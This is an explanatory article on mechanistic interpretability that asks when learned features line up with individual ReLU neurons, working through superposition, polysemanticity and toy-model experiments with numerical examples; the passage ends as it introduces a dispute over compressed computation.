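# When learned features line up with individual ReLU neurons: the evidence from toy models

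## Features, neurons and the ways they can fail to match

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to try to explain how it computes its answers. A basic question in the field is whether each neuron, the smallest unit of a network, stands for a single recognisable thing. Some image classifiers have neurons that respond to curves and little else. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons this specific seem to be rare in large language models, and asked why. Much of the evidence comes from toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data.

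### A small network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest useful kind has an input list, a middle list called the hidden layer, and an output list. Each position in the hidden layer is a neuron. To compute a neuron's value, the network multiplies each input by a weight, a number specific to the connection between that input and that neuron, and adds the results. The outputs are weighted sums of the hidden values. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds in examples, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

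A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a network needs another kind of function between or after them to compute anything more. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The ReLU can sit on the hidden layer, on the output or on both, and toy models differ on this more than summaries usually suggest. Elhage and colleagues put it on the output of their main model. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, described a layer with the ReLU on the neurons themselves.

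In symbols, write x for the input list with n entries, h for the hidden layer with m neurons, and W for the table of weights between them. The main model of Elhage and colleagues is then

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where Wᵀ is the same table of weights used in reverse and b is a list of constants. The network has to reproduce its input, so x′ should come out equal to x. That sounds pointless until m is smaller than n. Then the input has to pass through a layer with fewer numbers than it has itself, and one can look at how the weights manage it.

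### Why researchers use data they made up

A feature is a property of the input that varies independently, such as the presence of a curve in a picture or of a person's name in a sentence. It is hard to define the term more precisely. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions and leaned towards the third, that a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

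Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that anyone studying such a model has to postulate its features first. An example from Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, shows why this is a problem. A small network can multiply two numbers x and y by approximating the squares of x + y and x − y and subtracting one from the other. Its neurons look mixed if we take x and y as the features, because they respond to both, but we could equally take x + y as the natural feature, and then nothing is mixed.

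With artificial data, the researcher decides what counts as a feature. Each entry of the input list is one feature, drawn independently of the others. Scherlis and colleagues say that a neuron that combines such entries can confidently be called a mixture.

When the features are known, it is also possible to measure how much a neuron is shared between them. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) switched on each of 512 features alone and recorded how every neuron responded. They then scored each neuron by dividing its strongest response by the sum of all its positive responses. The score is 1 for a neuron that responds to only one feature and 0.25 for a neuron that responds equally to four. They counted a neuron as representing a single feature if it scored above 0.999, a threshold they called arbitrary. No such score exists for a language model,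 because there is no agreed list of features to switch on.

### Directions, and why a readable neuron is worth having

A feature's direction is the list of hidden neuron values when that feature is set to one and all others are set to zero. In the model above, this is one column of W. The direction lies in a space with one axis per neuron, and a feature is axis-aligned if its direction lies along a single axis, so that only one neuron changes. Axis alignment matters only where something in the architecture or the training treats the axes differently from other directions, such as a ReLU or a penalty that acts on each neuron separately.

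A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. A well-known example of a polysemantic neuron, from an image network, responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) credits this neuron with helping to popularise the idea. For real networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if it responds strongly to two concepts and changing its value by hand changes the network's behaviour on both.

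Monosemantic neurons are valuable because they let researchers understand a network one neuron at a time. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and that pushes the output towards or away from blue things when adjusted. If every neuron could be labelled this way, a researcher could trace which labelled neurons feed which others and work out the algorithm from the weights. If most neurons have several meanings, the tracing fails early because it is unclear which meaning passes along a given connection. Chan cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for 5,203 of them, fewer than 2%.

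### Four arrangements of two features

Two features and two neurons are enough to show how the match can fail. The example uses the model above without the constants b and with a training penalty on hidden activity, which makes the axes special. The hidden layer has no ReLU of its own, so its values can be negative. Lecomte and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Incidental polysemanticity*. The inner product in the table is calculated by multiplying the two directions entry by entry and adding the results, and it is zero when the directions are at right angles.

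| Arrangement | Direction of feature 1 | Direction of feature 2 | Inner product | What the neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron each | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | one feature each |
| Rotated | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | both neurons respond to both features |
| Overlapping | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.54 | both neurons respond to both features |
| Shared, with a spare | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | neuron 1 to both features, neuron 2 to neither |

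The first row shows the ideal arrangement, in which each neuron represents a single feature. The second row shows the same pair of arrows rotated by about 37 degrees. When only feature 1 is on, the hidden values are 0.8 and 0.6, so the output for feature 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1 and the output for feature 2 is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The network gives the same outputs as in the first row on every input, but neither neuron represents a single feature unless the arrows are rotated back.

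In the third row, feature 1 alone produces the correct output of 1 for itself but also a false output of 0.54 for feature 2, which is interference. The neurons are only moderately mixed (each scores 0.77 on Jermyn and colleagues' measure), but the outputs contain an error that was absent after the rotation.

In the fourth row, both features are perfectly axis-aligned, but they share one neuron and the other does nothing. The shared neuron is polysemantic, which shows that a feature's alignment doesn't guarantee that its neuron is monosemantic. Feature 1 drives the neuron to 1 and feature 2 drives it to −1. The ReLU on the output removes the negative reading each time, so the model recovers either feature correctly when it is active alone. When both are active at full strength, the hidden value is 1 − 1 = 0 and the model recovers neither.

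A ReLU on the hidden layer would set negative entries to zero, so feature 2 in the fourth row would activate no neuron. It would also rule out the rotated row in its pure form, because two arrows without negative entries can be perpendicular only if they share no neuron. Scherlis and colleagues draw the rotated case using the neurons' inputs before the ReLU.

### Which of these is superposition?

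Superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Two neurons can represent only two features at right angles, so adding a third requires some overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the symmetric case, with three vectors spaced 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair has an inner product of −0.5. When only one feature is active, the output ReLU removes the negative interference and recovery is exact. When all three are equally active, the vectors cancel, and the hidden layer is the same as for an empty input.

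This is crowding, which makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, and no rotation can undo it. In the overlapping row of the table, the features overlap as they do under crowding, but there is no shortage of neurons, since the two features could have had one each. The last three rows all contain polysemantic neurons, but none of them is superposition if that means having more features than dimensions. The overlapping row would become superposition if the layer had to represent more features than it has dimensions.

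Not all published definitions draw the line there, and the differences can cause confusion. Elhage and colleagues informally describe superposition as having more features than dimensions, but their formal test is whether the matrix of all inner products, WᵀW, lacks an inverse. The overlapping pair does not count as superposition under that test, because a readout with freely chosen weights can recover feature 1 exactly by computing 1.14 times the first neuron minus 0.33 times the second. The shared neuron does count, even though the other neuron is idle, because two features are combined into one number.

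Prieto and colleagues instead require that each feature overlap with at least one other and that some decoder recover all of them to a set accuracy. The overlapping pair meets both requirements, and so does the shared pair if its two features are seldom active together. Shi and colleagues calculated the accuracy for features that are either 0 or 1 and independently active with probability p. The ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 89% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.01. The best linear readout explains at most half.

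The plain count is the most useful of the three definitions for studying why neurons come to be shared, because it distinguishes a real shortage of room from a shared neuron with an idle neighbour. The other two group these cases together. The rotated pair meets none of the three definitions, which shows that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. Chan complains that researchers and grant-makers often treat the two as the same, and then mistake a method that undoes a rotation for a solution to crowding.

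### Three explanations

On the capacity view, features outnumber neurons, and a network reaches a lower loss by letting some features share neurons than by leaving the extra features out. On the accident view, random starting weights happen to make one neuron the best match for two features, and training strengthens both links even though other neurons are free. On the many-solutions view, arrangements with very different amounts of sharing can reach the same loss, so details such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) determine which arrangement a network ends up with.

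Lecomte and colleagues offered accident as a second origin of polysemantic neurons, compatible with the first, a shortage of neurons. A shortage guarantees that some features will share a neuron, and chance can determine which ones. One layer can also have a shortage when the next does not. Jermyn and colleagues compressed 512 features into 64 input dimensions and then, in some of their networks, passed them to 1,024 neurons, so the features outnumbered the input dimensions but not the neurons. Shi and colleagues, surveying the field in 2026, found that nobody had measured how much each cause contributes in trained networks outside the laboratory.

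## Why a ReLU layer favours one feature per neuron

The main model of Elhage and colleagues has a linear hidden layer, so a neuron's axis is no better than any other direction, and there is no reason to expect a feature to have its own neuron. A ReLU on the hidden layer changes this, because neurons whose outputs cannot be negative handle features badly when they are rotated away from the neurons' axes. The strength of the effect depends on what else is available to the network.

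### Rotating a linear hidden layer

With a linear hidden layer, the model comes down to x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Let O be an orthogonal matrix, meaning one that rotates or reflects the hidden layer without changing any length or angle, so that OᵀO is the identity matrix. Replacing W by OW gives

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW.

The weights affect the output only through WᵀW, so the rotated network gives the same output on every input and has the same loss. The rotation does change the individual entries of W, which is why Elhage and colleagues plotted WᵀW for this model instead.

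Plain gradient descent doesn't favour any angle either, provided the starting weights have no preferred direction, because rotating those weights rotates every later step with them. As expected, when small versions of the model with two hidden neurons were trained many times, the feature directions were spread evenly around the circle. A few of these networks will have a feature almost exactly on an axis by chance.

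### The same rotation with a hidden ReLU

Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer as well gives h = ReLU(Wx) and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Suppose b is zero and two features have weights (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707), which are at right angles to each other and 45 degrees from the axes. When only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, the neurons receive −0.707 and 0.707, and the ReLU sets the first to zero. The output for feature 1 is then 0.707 × 0 + 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5 when it should be 0, and the output for feature 2 is −0.707 × 0 + 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5 when it should be 1.

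| Active at strength 1 | Hidden values | Outputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (0.707, 0.707) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Feature 2 | (0, 0.707) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Both | (0, 1.414) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first neuron receives 0.707 × (feature 1 − feature 2). When feature 2 is larger, this input is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and both outputs become the average of the two features. When the features are equal, the input is already zero, so the last row is correct.

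The error grows smoothly with the angle. If we start with one neuron per feature and rotate both directions anticlockwise by an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, the squared errors of the two outputs add up to sin²θ when feature 2 is active alone at strength 1. This sum is 0.5 at 45 degrees and 0.36 for the rotated pair (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) from the earlier table. It is zero only when θ is zero. The same rotation left the loss unchanged in the linear model, but here it raises the loss, so gradient descent can follow the slope back to the axes.

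### Why non-negative vectors at right angles cannot share a neuron

The example is a case of a general fact with a very short proof. Let u be the list of hidden values that one feature produces when it is active alone, and v the list that another feature produces. After a ReLU, neither list has a negative entry. Their inner product is

u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₘvₘ,

and every term in this sum is zero or more. The sum can be zero only if every term is zero, so at each neuron either u or v must be zero. Two non-negative vectors at right angles therefore have no active neuron in common.

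Suppose the network reads each feature out along the same non-negative vector that the feature produces. Interference between two features is then the inner product of their vectors. Since neither vector has negative entries, removing all interference leaves each neuron with at most one feature. A feature may still use several neurons, but it needs at least one, so m neurons can represent at most m features without interference.

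### Three ways round it

The simplest way to let the layer rotate is to add a bias to the hidden neurons. In the 45-degree example, adding 0.707 to the first neuron's input keeps it from falling below zero as long as both features stay between 0 and 1, so the ReLU has no effect. Feature 2 alone still gives raw readouts of 0.5 and 0.5, but output biases of −0.5 and +0.5 correct these to 0 and 1, and the same biases give the right answer on every other input in that range. The layer is then linear again and can rotate freely, at least by moderate amounts.

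Elhage and colleagues found that when the hidden layer had a bias, training made all the biases positive, which moved the neurons into the range where they behave linearly. Without a bias but with enough features, the model learned a substitute for it by averaging over many features. They considered this a significant drawback of the hidden-ReLU model, although small versions without a bias did produce neurons dedicated to single features.

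A separate decoder, whose weights are independent of the encoder's, also removes the pressure toward one feature per neuron. In the overlapping pair from the earlier table, (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), all the numbers and the features are positive, so the hidden ReLUs leave the values unchanged. A decoder with freely chosen weights can therefore recover both features exactly, even though each neuron responds to both. The proof doesn't apply here because a decoder with negative weights can recover the features without the two hidden vectors being at right angles.

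Even tied weights do not force each feature onto its own neuron if the layer has more neurons than features. For example, with three neurons, feature 1 can have the weights (0.707, 0.707, −0.707) and feature 2 the weights (−0.707, 0.707, 0.707). The outer two neurons receive the same difference with opposite signs, so when the ReLU sets one to zero, the other still carries the difference. The readout is exact for every combination of non-negative features, yet the middle neuron responds to both. The total squared activity is the same as with one neuron per feature, but the squared weights add up to 3 instead of 2, so a training penalty on squared weights would favour the separate arrangement.

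### What non-negativity costs

The positive bias also has a drawback, since it keeps a neuron active when no feature is present. A line of theory from neuroscience starts from the energy this activity uses, and from the fact that biological neurons cannot fire at a negative rate. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) asked which arrangement of features uses the least energy, measured as the average of the summed squared activities.

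Their first theorem covers independent features with mean zero and variance σ², each ranging from −a to a. Neuron j computes a weighted sum of the features plus a bias, and its value must never be negative. Because the features are independent, they sometimes all take their worst values together, so the lowest value of the weighted sum is −a times the sum of the absolute weights |Wⱼₖ|. The cheapest permissible bias cancels exactly that. The neuron's energy is then

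σ² Σₖ Wⱼₖ² + a² (Σₖ |Wⱼₖ|)².

Expanding the second square gives more terms in Wⱼₖ² and cross terms a²|Wⱼₖ||Wⱼₗ|, one for each ordered pair of different features on the same neuron. The theorem holds the total variance of the hidden layer fixed, because otherwise setting all activity to zero would be the minimum. This fixes the sum of the squared weights, so only the cross terms are left to minimise. They are all zero only if each neuron has a nonzero weight for at most one feature.

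For example, a neuron that computes 0.8 times feature 1 minus 0.6 times feature 2 needs a bias of 1.4a. The neuron at right angles to it needs the same bias, so the squared biases add up to 3.92a². If each neuron computes only one feature, each needs a bias of a, and the squared biases add up to 2a².

In the second theorem, the network receives linear mixtures of the features instead of the features themselves. It must reproduce those mixtures exactly through a linear readout with a fixed sum of squared weights. If the mixing vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the optimal code again has one feature per neuron. The theorem as first published was wrong because it did not require the hidden values to be a linear function of the features. The corrected version includes a counterexample in which they are not.

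The counterexample has two features, uniform between −1 and 1, and four neurons. Rotating the features by 45 degrees gives two mixed quantities, each with one neuron for its positive part and another for its negative part. Every neuron responds to both features, and the average energy is 2/3, half the 4/3 of the best linear code with the same readout budget. Whittington and colleagues prove that no non-negative code with that budget can use less energy. Splitting the original features into positive and negative parts also has an average energy of 2/3, because rotation doesn't change the sum of squares. The mixed and separate codes therefore tie, and minimising energy doesn't favour either one in a ReLU layer with enough neurons.

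The evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental. Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks with one hidden layer on mixtures of six independent, uniformly distributed features. Neurons specialised when training combined non-negativity with penalties on both activity and weights, but mixed features when any one of the three was left out. Networks with five ReLU layers also separated the features in every layer. When the researchers cubed the inputs, so that the early layers had to compute a nonlinear function, only the later layers separated the features.

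In another test, a sparsity penalty alone did not separate the six features, so the ReLU doesn't seem to help merely by making activity sparse. The penalty did separate categories, where exactly one is active at a time. Rarely active features are closer to that case than to six quantities that are always present.

### When the features are not independent

The result does not require the features to be independent. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied a linear autoencoder, a network that reproduces its own input. Theirs had non-negative hidden values, more neurons than features, and penalties on squared activity and squared weights. They derived a necessary and sufficient condition for every neuron in the lowest-penalty solution to carry at most one feature.

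The condition depends on whether features reach their extremes together. If two features represented by separate neurons require biases of b₁ and b₂, and both sometimes hit their minimum on the same input, a neuron that combines them with positive weights requires a bias of b₁ + b₂, and (b₁ + b₂)² is more than b₁² + b₂². If the features never reach their minimums together, a smaller bias is enough, and the combined neuron may have a lower penalty than the separate pair.

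The general test compares two shapes on a plot of the data, with each feature centred on its mean. One is the convex hull, which is the shape a rubber band would make around the points. The other is an ellipse calculated from the features' minima and covariances. The features get separate neurons if and only if the ellipse fits inside the hull.

For two uncorrelated features that range from −1 to 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. If the data fill the whole square, the circle fits inside it. If all four corners are cut equally, so that the two absolute values never add up to more than 1.2, the cut edges pass 0.85 from the centre, inside the circle. A neuron that computes 0.707 times the sum of the features then needs a bias of only 0.85. Its squared bias is 0.72, which is less than the total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for two neurons that each read one feature with weight 0.707. Mixing gives the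 smaller total whenever the limit on the sum of absolute values is below about 1.41.

Dorrell and colleagues tested the condition on many generated datasets. It predicted which datasets gave separate neurons, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not. In one dataset, removing a single point turned a separated solution into a mixed one. They then trained a ReLU network on images with one lit pixel to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. Removing the corners of the set of region and position combinations mixed the neurons badly, but removing the diagonal did not. Correlations that left every combination possible caused less mixing than removing corners. The same pattern appeared in an autoencoder trained on realistic images.

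The independent features of most toy models pass this test because every combination of their extreme values can occur. But the theory assumes perfect reconstruction, so even one very rare data point can matter a lot. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some reconstruction error, such points did not affect what the network learned.

How often features are active affects the size of the energy difference, even where it doesn't affect the yes-or-no condition. Take two independent features that are each active with probability p and uniform between 0 and 1 when active. A shared neuron with equal positive weights needs no bias, and it uses extra energy only on inputs where both features are active. By the formula for mean squared activity, it uses a fraction 3p/4 more energy than two separate neurons with the same weights. That is 37.5% more at p = 0.5 but less than 1% more at p = 0.01, so the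 energy argument against this kind of sharing is correct but very weak for rare features.

### Which rotations survive

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, revisit the rotation argument and ask which rotations keep a code non-negative. If the activities of different neurons vary differently enough, any rotation other than a permutation, which only relabels the neurons, pushes some value below zero. They prove this with a condition much like the ellipse test.

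In a layer with two neurons and one feature per neuron, if each feature is sometimes active alone, the data include points on both axes. Even a slight rotation would then give one of those points a negative activity, which a ReLU cannot output. If the two features were always active together in similar proportions, the data might lie between 20 and 70 degrees from the first axis. A rotation of up to 20 degrees either way would then keep every activity non-negative, so the features would not have to line up with individual neurons.

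The paper also extends the earlier condition to features whose input directions overlap. The penalty on weights then pushes their hidden directions to overlap too. This can mix features that would otherwise have separated, and in some datasets it separates features that would otherwise have mixed.

The most efficient non-negative code for one variable sometimes uses two kinds of neuron, one whose activity rises with the variable and one whose activity falls, as in the retina. If the variable is never negative, the code uses only the rising kind when the probability of a zero exceeds the squared mean divided by the mean square. For a feature that is uniform between 0 and 1 when active, this means the probability of being active must be below 4/7, or about 57%. Sparse features in toy models are well below this limit.

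### Other sources of special axes

Any function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks the rotation symmetry, so functions that allow negative values can single out the neurons too. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested whether learned representations align with the axes along which the function is applied. Bird trained small autoencoders on handwritten digits and colour photographs. The autoencoders used tanh, an S-shaped function with both negative and positive outputs, but applied it along a rotated set of axes instead of the usual neurons. Bird measured alignment by sweeping a narrow cone from one axis to another and counting the activations inside it. After training, the activations clustered around the rotated axes, with no comparable clustering around the standard ones. Before training, they clustered around neither set. So the alignment follows the activation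 function, and the neurons are special only because designers normally apply the function there.

A second study, Bird's (2025) *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, removed the special axes altogether by replacing ordinary tanh with a version that shortens the whole hidden vector without changing its direction. The two functions agree exactly along the axes and differ elsewhere. Activations tended to form discrete clusters arranged around the axes with ordinary tanh, but stayed continuous with the direction-preserving version. A similar comparison using leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values without removing them, suggested the same pattern. In preliminary results, the clustering went with higher reconstruction error, so alignment may make reconstruction worse.

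These experiments show that an activation function can make representations cluster near its axes even when negative values are allowed. They are weaker evidence for one feature per neuron, because nobody knows the true features of a photograph, and a cluster near an axis could contain several features.

The training objective can also single out axes. Matryoshka learning trains a list of numbers so that its first few entries are useful on their own. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) reports that individual coordinates take on consistent roles under this training, with larger coordinates carrying more information about the task. Certain kinds of noise in the hidden layer and penalties on absolute activity also single out axes, and both matter for the accident view.

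Features do not always line up with the neuron axes, even when training treats those axes differently from other directions. Dropout does this by setting each hidden value to zero at random during training, with a fixed probability. It was tested on the original model with a linear hidden layer, using equally important features that were active with probability 0.2. The feature directions avoided the axes at low dropout rates and lined up with them above about 50%. The same alignment appeared in models with more than two hidden neurons. This may be because dropout is more likely to disturb a feature that is spread over several neurons. At a rate of 50%, a feature on one neuron is undisturbed half the time, and a feature on two neurons a quarter of the time. That could explain the alignment at high rates but not the avoidance at low ones. With dense features the effect was much weaker or absent,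 and it is unclear why.

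## The capacity view in experiments

A network with fewer neurons than features can leave some features out or let several share a neuron. Leaving a feature out causes an error whenever that feature is active, which happens with probability p. Some of the errors from sharing occur only when two features that share a neuron are active on the same input, which happens with probability p² if the features are independent. Halving p therefore halves the errors from leaving a feature out but cuts these collision errors to a quarter. If the capacity view is right, making features rarer should be enough to turn single-feature neurons into shared ones, even with the numbers of features and neurons fixed.

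Elhage and colleagues first saw this pattern in their main model, which has a linear hidden layer. This version had five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions. With dense features, the network represented the two most important features in a dimension each and did not represent the other three. At a sparsity of 0.8 it represented four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 0.9 it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. A linear hidden layer has no special axes, so this experiment couldn't show what happens to individual neurons, and they added a ReLU to the hidden layer to study that.

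### Ten features and five neurons

The model is h = ReLU(Wx), x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with n = 10 features and m = 5 neurons. Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The loss multiplies the squared error on feature i by 0.75ⁱ, so the tenth feature counts about 7.5% as much as the first. Elhage and colleagues varied only p.

| Activity p | Single-feature neurons | Shared neurons | Features represented | Code on the shared neurons |
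|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.5 and above | 5 | 0 | 5 | none |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | three features on two neurons |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 | five features on three neurons |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 | six features on four neurons |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 | eight features on five neurons |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 5 | 10 | a pair of neurons for each feature |

They described the top row as a regime in which every feature gets a dedicated neuron. The network has only five neurons for ten features, so this can be true only of the features it represents, and it must leave out the other five. If those are the five least important, they carry about 19% of the total importance. The network can still output a constant for each of them through b, which is better than outputting zero when a feature is active half the time.

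In every row below the top one, the network represents more features than it has neurons, and it accepts some interference in exchange.

Between p = 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features each keep their own neuron, and the next three share two neurons through a binary code. One of these three activates only the first neuron, another only the second, and the third activates both. In a simplified version with round weights and no constants, feature A has the weights (1, −1), B has (−1, 1) and C has (0.5, 0.5).

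| Active at strength 1 | Hidden values | Outputs for A, B, C | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The squared errors in the first three rows add up to 0.75. If A and B each had a neuron and the network ignored C, the total would be 1, all from C. So the code is better as long as only one feature is active at a time. When A and B are both active, they cancel and the network loses both, whereas dedicated neurons would have preserved them.

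Which arrangement has the lower error depends on how often such collisions happen. Suppose the three features are equally important and always have strength 1 when active. If p is below about 0.12, the code then has a lower expected error than two dedicated neurons plus the best constant guess for C. The trained networks switched at a much higher activity, around 0.5, but they could adjust their weights and constants, and their features were rarely at full strength.

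The codes at lower activity use more neurons per feature. At p = 0.12, one of the four shared neurons separates important features from unimportant ones. Each important feature also activates two of the other three neurons, and each unimportant feature activates one, so the code can represent three of each. Between 0.05 and 0.08, a similar code uses all five neurons. One neuron again separates features by importance, and the other four distinguish four features by sets of three neurons and four by single neurons. At 0.04 and below, each feature has a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. The code at 0.15 has no simple description.

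Even when features share neurons in this model, most features still correspond to a definite set of neurons, though no single neuron in the set identifies the feature. The change from dedicated to shared happens neuron by neuron, so at intermediate activity the same network contains both kinds.

### The best of 1,000 runs

Networks this small were hard to train, so for each activity level p, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 of them and showed the one with the lowest loss. They reported that typical solutions were often similar, and that the best network had the same configuration of weights over ranges of p.

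Selecting the network with the lowest loss out of 1,000 makes the experiment good evidence about which arrangement is best. If features share neurons in that network, the sharing is unlikely to be a training failure. The experiment therefore tests the capacity view, which holds that sharing lowers the loss when neurons are scarce. The same group also found that a penalty on hidden activity could remove superposition from their toy models, but that doing so raised the loss.

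The lowest-loss run of 1,000 is much weaker evidence about what an ordinary training run produces. An arrangement that appears in only one run in 200 has a better than 99% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 runs, and if it has the lowest loss, the figure shows it. Selecting the lowest-loss run would also hide accidental sharing, because a network that put two features on one neuron and left another neuron idle would usually have a higher loss and be discarded. The table above doesn't show how common such networks were.

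The task is a separate weakness. A hidden ReLU only restricts how a network can copy its input, so training bypasses it with positive biases when possible. In real networks, the computation requires activation functions. The codes in the table might therefore be workarounds for an obstacle that the researchers introduced.

### A task that needs the ReLU

To answer this objection, they trained a network to output the absolute value of every feature. The values of active features were now drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the model became h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b), with separate weights for the two layers.

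Computing an absolute value exactly takes two ReLU neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One neuron is not enough, because |x| falls and then rises as x goes from −1 to 1, while the output of a neuron that reads only x can either rise or fall, but not both. Multiplying that output by a weight, adding a constant and applying the output ReLU doesn't change this.

For the same reason, the network can't bypass the hidden ReLU here. If all the hidden neurons stayed in their linear range, each output would be the ReLU of a weighted sum. Such an output can't fall and then rise as one feature changes, so the network would fail at the task.

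With n = 3 features and m = 6 neurons, the network had exactly two neurons available per feature. The trained network used one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side, then added their outputs. Each of the six neurons responded to a single feature.

The main experiment used n = 100 features and m = 40 neurons, with the importance of feature i falling as 0.8^i. Computing all 100 absolute values exactly would take 200 neurons, and 40 neurons are enough for 20.

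| Activity p | Average number of active features | What the neurons respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | one feature each |
| 0.3 | 30 | one feature each |
| 0.1 | 10 | a few neurons are slightly shared |
| 0.03 | 3 | a small number are heavily shared, among features of low importance |
| 0.01 | 1 | more neurons are shared |
| 0.003 | 0.3 | shared neurons carry still more features |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | all neurons are heavily shared |

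As in the copying task, features shared neurons more when they were rarer, but this time the task required the hidden ReLU. This is the paper's best evidence for the capacity view. At p = 0.001, only about one input in 200 has two or more active features, so neurons can carry many features with few collisions.

The importance curve is so steep that the 20 most important features carry almost 99% of the total importance. The sharing that appears at p = 0.03, in the middle of the table, is therefore mostly a way to get some value from the other 80, while the most important features tend to keep their own neurons. Sharing reaches every neuron only at the lowest activity.

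Many of the shared neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for several others. Such a neuron seems to represent a single feature if one examines only its strongest activations, because the other features activate it more weakly. Elhage and colleagues noted that language-model neurons had shown the same pattern, but considered the resemblance only suggestive.

The sweep is also limited because Elhage and colleagues judged by eye, from plots of the weights, how heavily each neuron was shared. They chose 100 and 40 because the effect appeared at those sizes and the plots stayed readable, although the task is easier to learn with more neurons. Changing p changes the task, so losses at different values of p are not comparable, and the experiment can't measure how much extra computation the sharing makes possible.

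### How two features share an absolute-value neuron

In one network with only a little sharing, Elhage and colleagues worked out what most of the shared weights did. The simplest shared neuron would compute ReLU(a − b) and feed both outputs with weight 1. It would compute |a| when a is positive and |b| when b is negative, but each feature would produce a full-strength false reading in the other's output.

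The trained network used unequal weights instead. In the paper's example, the neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2), with output weights of 1/2 for a and 2 for b. When only b is active, at −1, the neuron's value is 0.5. The output for b is correctly 1, and the false output for a is only 0.25. When only a is active, at 1, the neuron's value is 2. The output for a is correctly 1, but the output for b is 4 when it should be 0.

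A second neuron corrects the large error by pushing the output for b down when a is positive. If it contributes −5 in this example, the output for b becomes 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU turns into zero. Both features now work when they are active alone, apart from the small false reading of 0.25.

The outputs are still wrong when both features are active. With a = 1 and b = −1, the shared neuron's value is 2.5, so the output for a is 1.25 and the output for b is 5 − 5 = 0. The value of b is lost, which matters little if the two features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues found two instances of this arrangement in the network they examined, plus a few other small weights that they thought acted as conditional biases. Shi and colleagues point out that this establishes the mechanism only for that network.

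### The compressed-computation dispute

The absolute-value network suggests that a layer can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. This is called computation in superposition, and it is a stronger claim than that a layer can store more features than it has dimensions. Hand-designed weights can do it. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 design by Hänni and colleagues that computes AND for every pair of d binary inputs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and activates when at least two are on. To read out the AND of one pair, the design averages the neurons connected to both inputs. The number of neurons needed grows only as the eighth power of log d, but for a million inputs that is about 25 billion, before constant factors.

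Newgas (2025) noted in *Compressed Computation* that researchers had done little to investigate whether training finds such solutions. In 2025 a dispute began over a network that seemed to be a clear example of training finding one. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) had built the network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. It had 100 sparse features between −1 and 1, and 50 hidden ReLU neurons. For each feature x, it had to output x + ReLU(x).

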